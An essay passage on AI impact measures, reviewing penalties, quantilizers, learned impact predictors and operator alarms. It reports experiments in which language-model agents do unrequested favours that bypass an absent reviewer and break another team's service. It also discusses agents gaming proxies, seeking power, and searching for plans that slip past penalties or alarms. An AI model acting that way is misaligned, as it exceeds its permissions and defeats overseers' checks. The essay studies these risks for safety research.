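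Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world beyond recognition. Their more practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded based on the number of outages and the results of simulated tests. If the agent did nothing, the operator would keep its current grid. If it acted at random, it would hardly ever write a change that anyone accepted. The agent becomes dangerous when it is competent enough to change the grid while keeping the rewarded numbers high.

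The result may not cover an impact penalty with an inaction baseline. The model assumes that the proxy depends on the environment only through the designers' preferences, but the agent infers this baseline from the world itself. Because people have shaped the world for a long time, the baseline contains a great deal of information about what they want that nobody had to write down. This is the strongest reason to expect an impact penalty to do better than an ordinary proxy. But the designers still have to choose the tracked variables and the deviation measure, and the information argument applies to those choices.

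The earlier definition of catastrophe in this work depended on how badly things would go if a very competent agent pursued a goal unrelated to human preferences. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues call that approach problematic because its validity depends on facts about the environment that are far from obvious. Their newer definition is based on the baseline and orthogonal values, and involves no imagined agent.

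*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds another source of error. Even if designers specified the right objective, training might not produce a model that pursues it, because models have limited capacity and data, and training rarely finds the best solution. People often assume that it will, which the paper calls the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. The paper argues that, given such errors, strong optimisation would lead to a loss of human control, provided that capable agents tend to seek resources and power whatever their goals (instrumental convergence). It concludes that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. Someone who doubts instrumental convergence could accept the rest of the argument but reject this conclusion.

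### A penalty on harmful favours

Experiments with current agents show that a penalty can work when the harm is specific and detectable. In the main test in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, two copies of a language model, Alice and Bob, work on separate tasks in the same software project. Alice needs a change to a file that Bob owns, but the reviewer she is supposed to ask is unavailable. Bob has permission to edit the file and often makes the change for her, although nobody told him to help and he gets no reward for it.

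The experiment on penalties used "trap" tasks, where the obvious change breaks a service belonging to an absent team. Every trap also has a safe solution that meets Alice's needs equally well. The researchers ran 20 sequences of 10 trap tasks with GPT-6-Luna. They compared the default setting with a penalty for harming the absent team and with two kinds of automatic feedback. Raw feedback listed the recently edited files if something broke, while causal feedback identified the code responsible. Converting the published rates into counts out of 200 tasks gives:

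| Setting | Favours | Harmful favours | Safe favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 155 (77.5%) | 68 (43.9% of favours) | 87 |
| Penalty for harm | 141 (70.5%) | 34 (24.1%) | 107 |
| Raw feedback | 165 (82.5%) | 42 (25.5%) | 123 |
| Causal feedback | 174 (87.0%) | 36 (20.7%) | 138 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours. It also made Bob less helpful, as his rate of favours and Alice's success rate both fell by 7 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from Bob choosing the safe solution more often, so the number of safe favours rose. If he had done fewer favours but been just as careless, about 62 would still have been harmful. Causal feedback reduced harm by almost as much while increasing the amount of help.

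In a related experiment, the researchers told the agents to edit only what their own tasks required. This rule about actions was blunter, and it stopped all favours, including harmless ones.

This is encouraging evidence about penalties, but it barely tests the general argument. The absent team's own tests determined whether a favour was harmful, so any harm they didn't check would not appear in the table. The safe solution was always available and worked equally well for Alice, so the agents could avoid measured harm without moving it elsewhere. They also had only ten tasks to adapt, whereas an agent trained against a penalty may get millions of attempts to find its gaps.

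### Small tasks and limited search

One reply to the general argument is that most useful tasks are small. If the task reward has a cap that ordinary plans can nearly reach, the agent can earn almost all of the reward without searching through strange plans.

This is true of the reward but not of the penalty. An agent that maximises u − μR can finish its task and still raise its score by finding a plan with a smaller R. The reservoir agent, for example, has already earned its 10 points when it looks for water to import. Designers could remove this incentive by penalising only impact above some allowance. With an allowance of 4 cm, watering the field scores 10 and importing water lowers the score to 9.6, so the agent leaves the valley alone. But the designers would have to know roughly how much impact the task requires, and the agent could use any spare allowance as it liked.

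Another approach is mild optimisation, which means building agents that don't push for the highest possible score. One design, the quantilizer, starts from a collection of plans that a trusted source, such as a person, might produce. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the top few per cent. Picking from the top 1% makes a bad plan at most 100 times more likely to be chosen than picking at random from the whole collection. So if one plan in a million leads to disaster, the chance of choosing such a plan is at most 1 in 10,000, however badly the score is flawed.

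*Reframing Impact*, a series of essays by Turner, treats quantilizers as the most plausible alternative to impact measures, but points out that a larger share of an agent's plans could be catastrophic if the agent is already powerful. If that share were one in 100, every plan in the top 1% might be catastrophic, and the quantilizer's guarantee would be worthless.

Mild optimisation may also achieve little. Kwa and colleagues consider an agent that picks at random among all plans scoring above a threshold. If the error in the score is independent of the true value and has a much heavier tail, the average true value of the chosen plans returns to the average for all plans as the threshold rises, because most high-scoring plans are ones with large errors. If the errors are independent and light-tailed, the average true value rises with the threshold.

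Marklund and colleagues are more optimistic about limits. In their model, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results, much as considering 30 plans did better than considering one or 10,000. In that example, though, the right number of plans depended on how common the loopholes were, which designers would not know in advance. Designers could raise the limit gradually and watch for harm, but Armstrong and Levinstein's worry about lowering μ in steps applies here too, since the next step may skip the useful range.

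### Learning what matters from people

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose work on learning from human preferences contributed to RLHF, argues that designers shouldn't define impact by hand. In a discussion attached to the LessWrong article *Low impact*, he proposes an agent that avoids changing a variable if it predicts that a person would call the change problematic.

Christiano argues that this should be at least as good as teaching the agent a definition of impact. Suppose the agent can learn what a big change is but not the more complicated idea of an important one. If 1% of big changes are important, a reasonable learner will predict at least as well as one that gives every big change a 1% chance of being important. If the agent treats its uncertainty cautiously, it will avoid big changes or ask about them. He adds that learning has a better record than hand-written rules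 and fits into existing systems more easily, and that "low impact" is unlikely to have a neat theoretical definition.

Yudkowsky doubts that such predictions would hold up in new situations, especially in the limited systems he expects people to build. A network trained to flag dangerous changes might learn a peculiar version of the concept that works in training but fails when the AI gains new options, just as the right pattern of static can fool an image classifier. If impact has a simple core that designers understand explicitly, they can check what the system has learned. He would be much less worried if an easily trained concept covered everything an AI shouldn't do and still left room for useful work.

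Christiano also cares about the step from a weak agent with simple plans to a smarter one with clever plans, which may include plans chosen because they look harmless. His argument about the 1% is strongest before that step. A learner can predict well on average and still be wrong about particular plans, and an agent that searches for plans with low predicted importance will find the ones whose importance the learner underestimates. If the agent considered 1,000 harmful plans and the learner wrongly approved just one, the agent might choose that one.

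Later developments have given some support to both Christiano and Yudkowsky. Developers now routinely train language models on learned judgements, which fits Christiano's view that learning would be easier to use. When models train too hard against a learned reward, their true performance declines, which fits Yudkowsky's concern. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does, so RLHF's success so far is a weak basis for predicting how learned measures would behave with much stronger agents.

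### Raising an alarm instead of subtracting points

Yudkowsky suggests a more modest use for an impact measure. The agent could list all the large effects of a proposed plan, sorted by size, and show them to its operators. The operators could approve the effects they wanted, such as more people being alive after a cure for cancer, and the agent would keep the others small. Then nobody would need a general rule for separating wanted effects from unwanted ones.

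If the measure only informs people and does not influence which plan the agent proposes, the agent has no reason to find plans that the measure misses. That removes the pressure in step 2 of the general argument, but the influence is difficult to keep out. Suppose a planner produces 1,000 plans, and the alarm correctly flags 989, correctly passes 10 and misses one that is harmful. If people reject everything flagged, one in 11 of the remaining plans is harmful, compared with one in 1,000 if the planner had rarely proposed anything worth flagging. An agent that learns from the rejections would make this worse by getting better at producing plans that pass. Yudkowsky also notes that an agent might look for effects that its operators would approve by mistake.

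People can also check only a limited number of effects. Yudkowsky imagines ten people who can together do 40 detailed checks and 400 quick ones a day. If the AI ranks the catastrophic effect 1,000th on its list, nobody will look at it. He expects any procedure sensitive enough to catch disasters to raise a huge number of false alarms, because the AI won't know enough to tell the difference. Christiano has more confidence in what predictors can safely handle on their own, which would leave people far fewer items to check.

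An alarm also depends on someone being there to respond. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, at least one favour bypassed the absent reviewer in 58.8% of test sequences across four models. The results on feedback are more promising, since they show that a warning to the agent itself can make its next action safer without any penalty. This works only if the agent already aims to avoid the harm it is warned about, which a pure score-maximiser would not.

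### Whether impact measures are worth pursuing

Some AI safety researchers expect work on impact measures to contribute little. Oliver Habryka recommended a grant for Turner's research, but wrote that he did not expect this line of work to make much concrete progress on the central problems of alignment. He valued Turner's way of doing research and had spoken to others who were excited by it.

One critic argues that any notion of impact must either depend on human values, fail to prevent some catastrophe, or stop the AI from doing anything useful. A defender asked for an example of a terrible outcome with a low objective impact and had yet to see one. That is a fair challenge to the claim that no good measure can exist, but it is less help to someone who has to write one down, because a plan can have a large impact in any ordinary sense and still get a penalty of 0 under a particular formula.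 This happens with the agent that controls the weather and times the rain to suit itself.

*Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* argues that a measure would have to capture basically everything people care about to make a flawed objective safe, and that it would then be unclear what the measure added. But the essay allows for a use outside the training objective. If researchers could inspect a trained model and verify that it behaves according to an impact measure, this would help them check whether the model had picked up goals of its own.

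Christiano doubts that low impact is the right goal in the situation he thinks most likely. He expects AI to make the world change ever faster while people gradually lose control, and he expects AI to be needed to manage those changes. Low impact is hard to define in such a world, and bad outcomes need not involve more change than good ones. He thinks a low-impact AI would make more sense if everyone had agreed not to transform the world and mainly feared doing so by accident. Turner himself has listed competition as a reason for pessimism, since a single developer who drops the penalty or sets it too low could undo everyone else's caution.

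Matthew Barnett's reply to the critics, *four ways an impact measure could help alignment*, is that they often expect impact measures to solve problems nobody meant them to solve. He describes these uses:

- A new AI that is still learning what people want could start with small jobs, such as doing the laundry, under a penalty that its designers relaxed as it gathered evidence.
- Developers could apply a penalty only during training and testing, when a model might have acquired dangerous goals without their knowledge.
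- A penalty could keep an AI with one limited job, such as answering questions, from reshaping the world in order to do it.
- Studying impact could clarify related ideas, such as mild optimisation and safe shutdown, even if nobody ever used a penalty.

The temporary uses fit the general argument best, because they rely on the measure while the agent's search is still relatively weak. They would also require designers to notice when the search was no longer weak. Barnett is unsure about some of his own proposals. He expects competitive AI to consist of many specialised services, and he thinks a general AI with an impact penalty might not be able to compete with systems without one.
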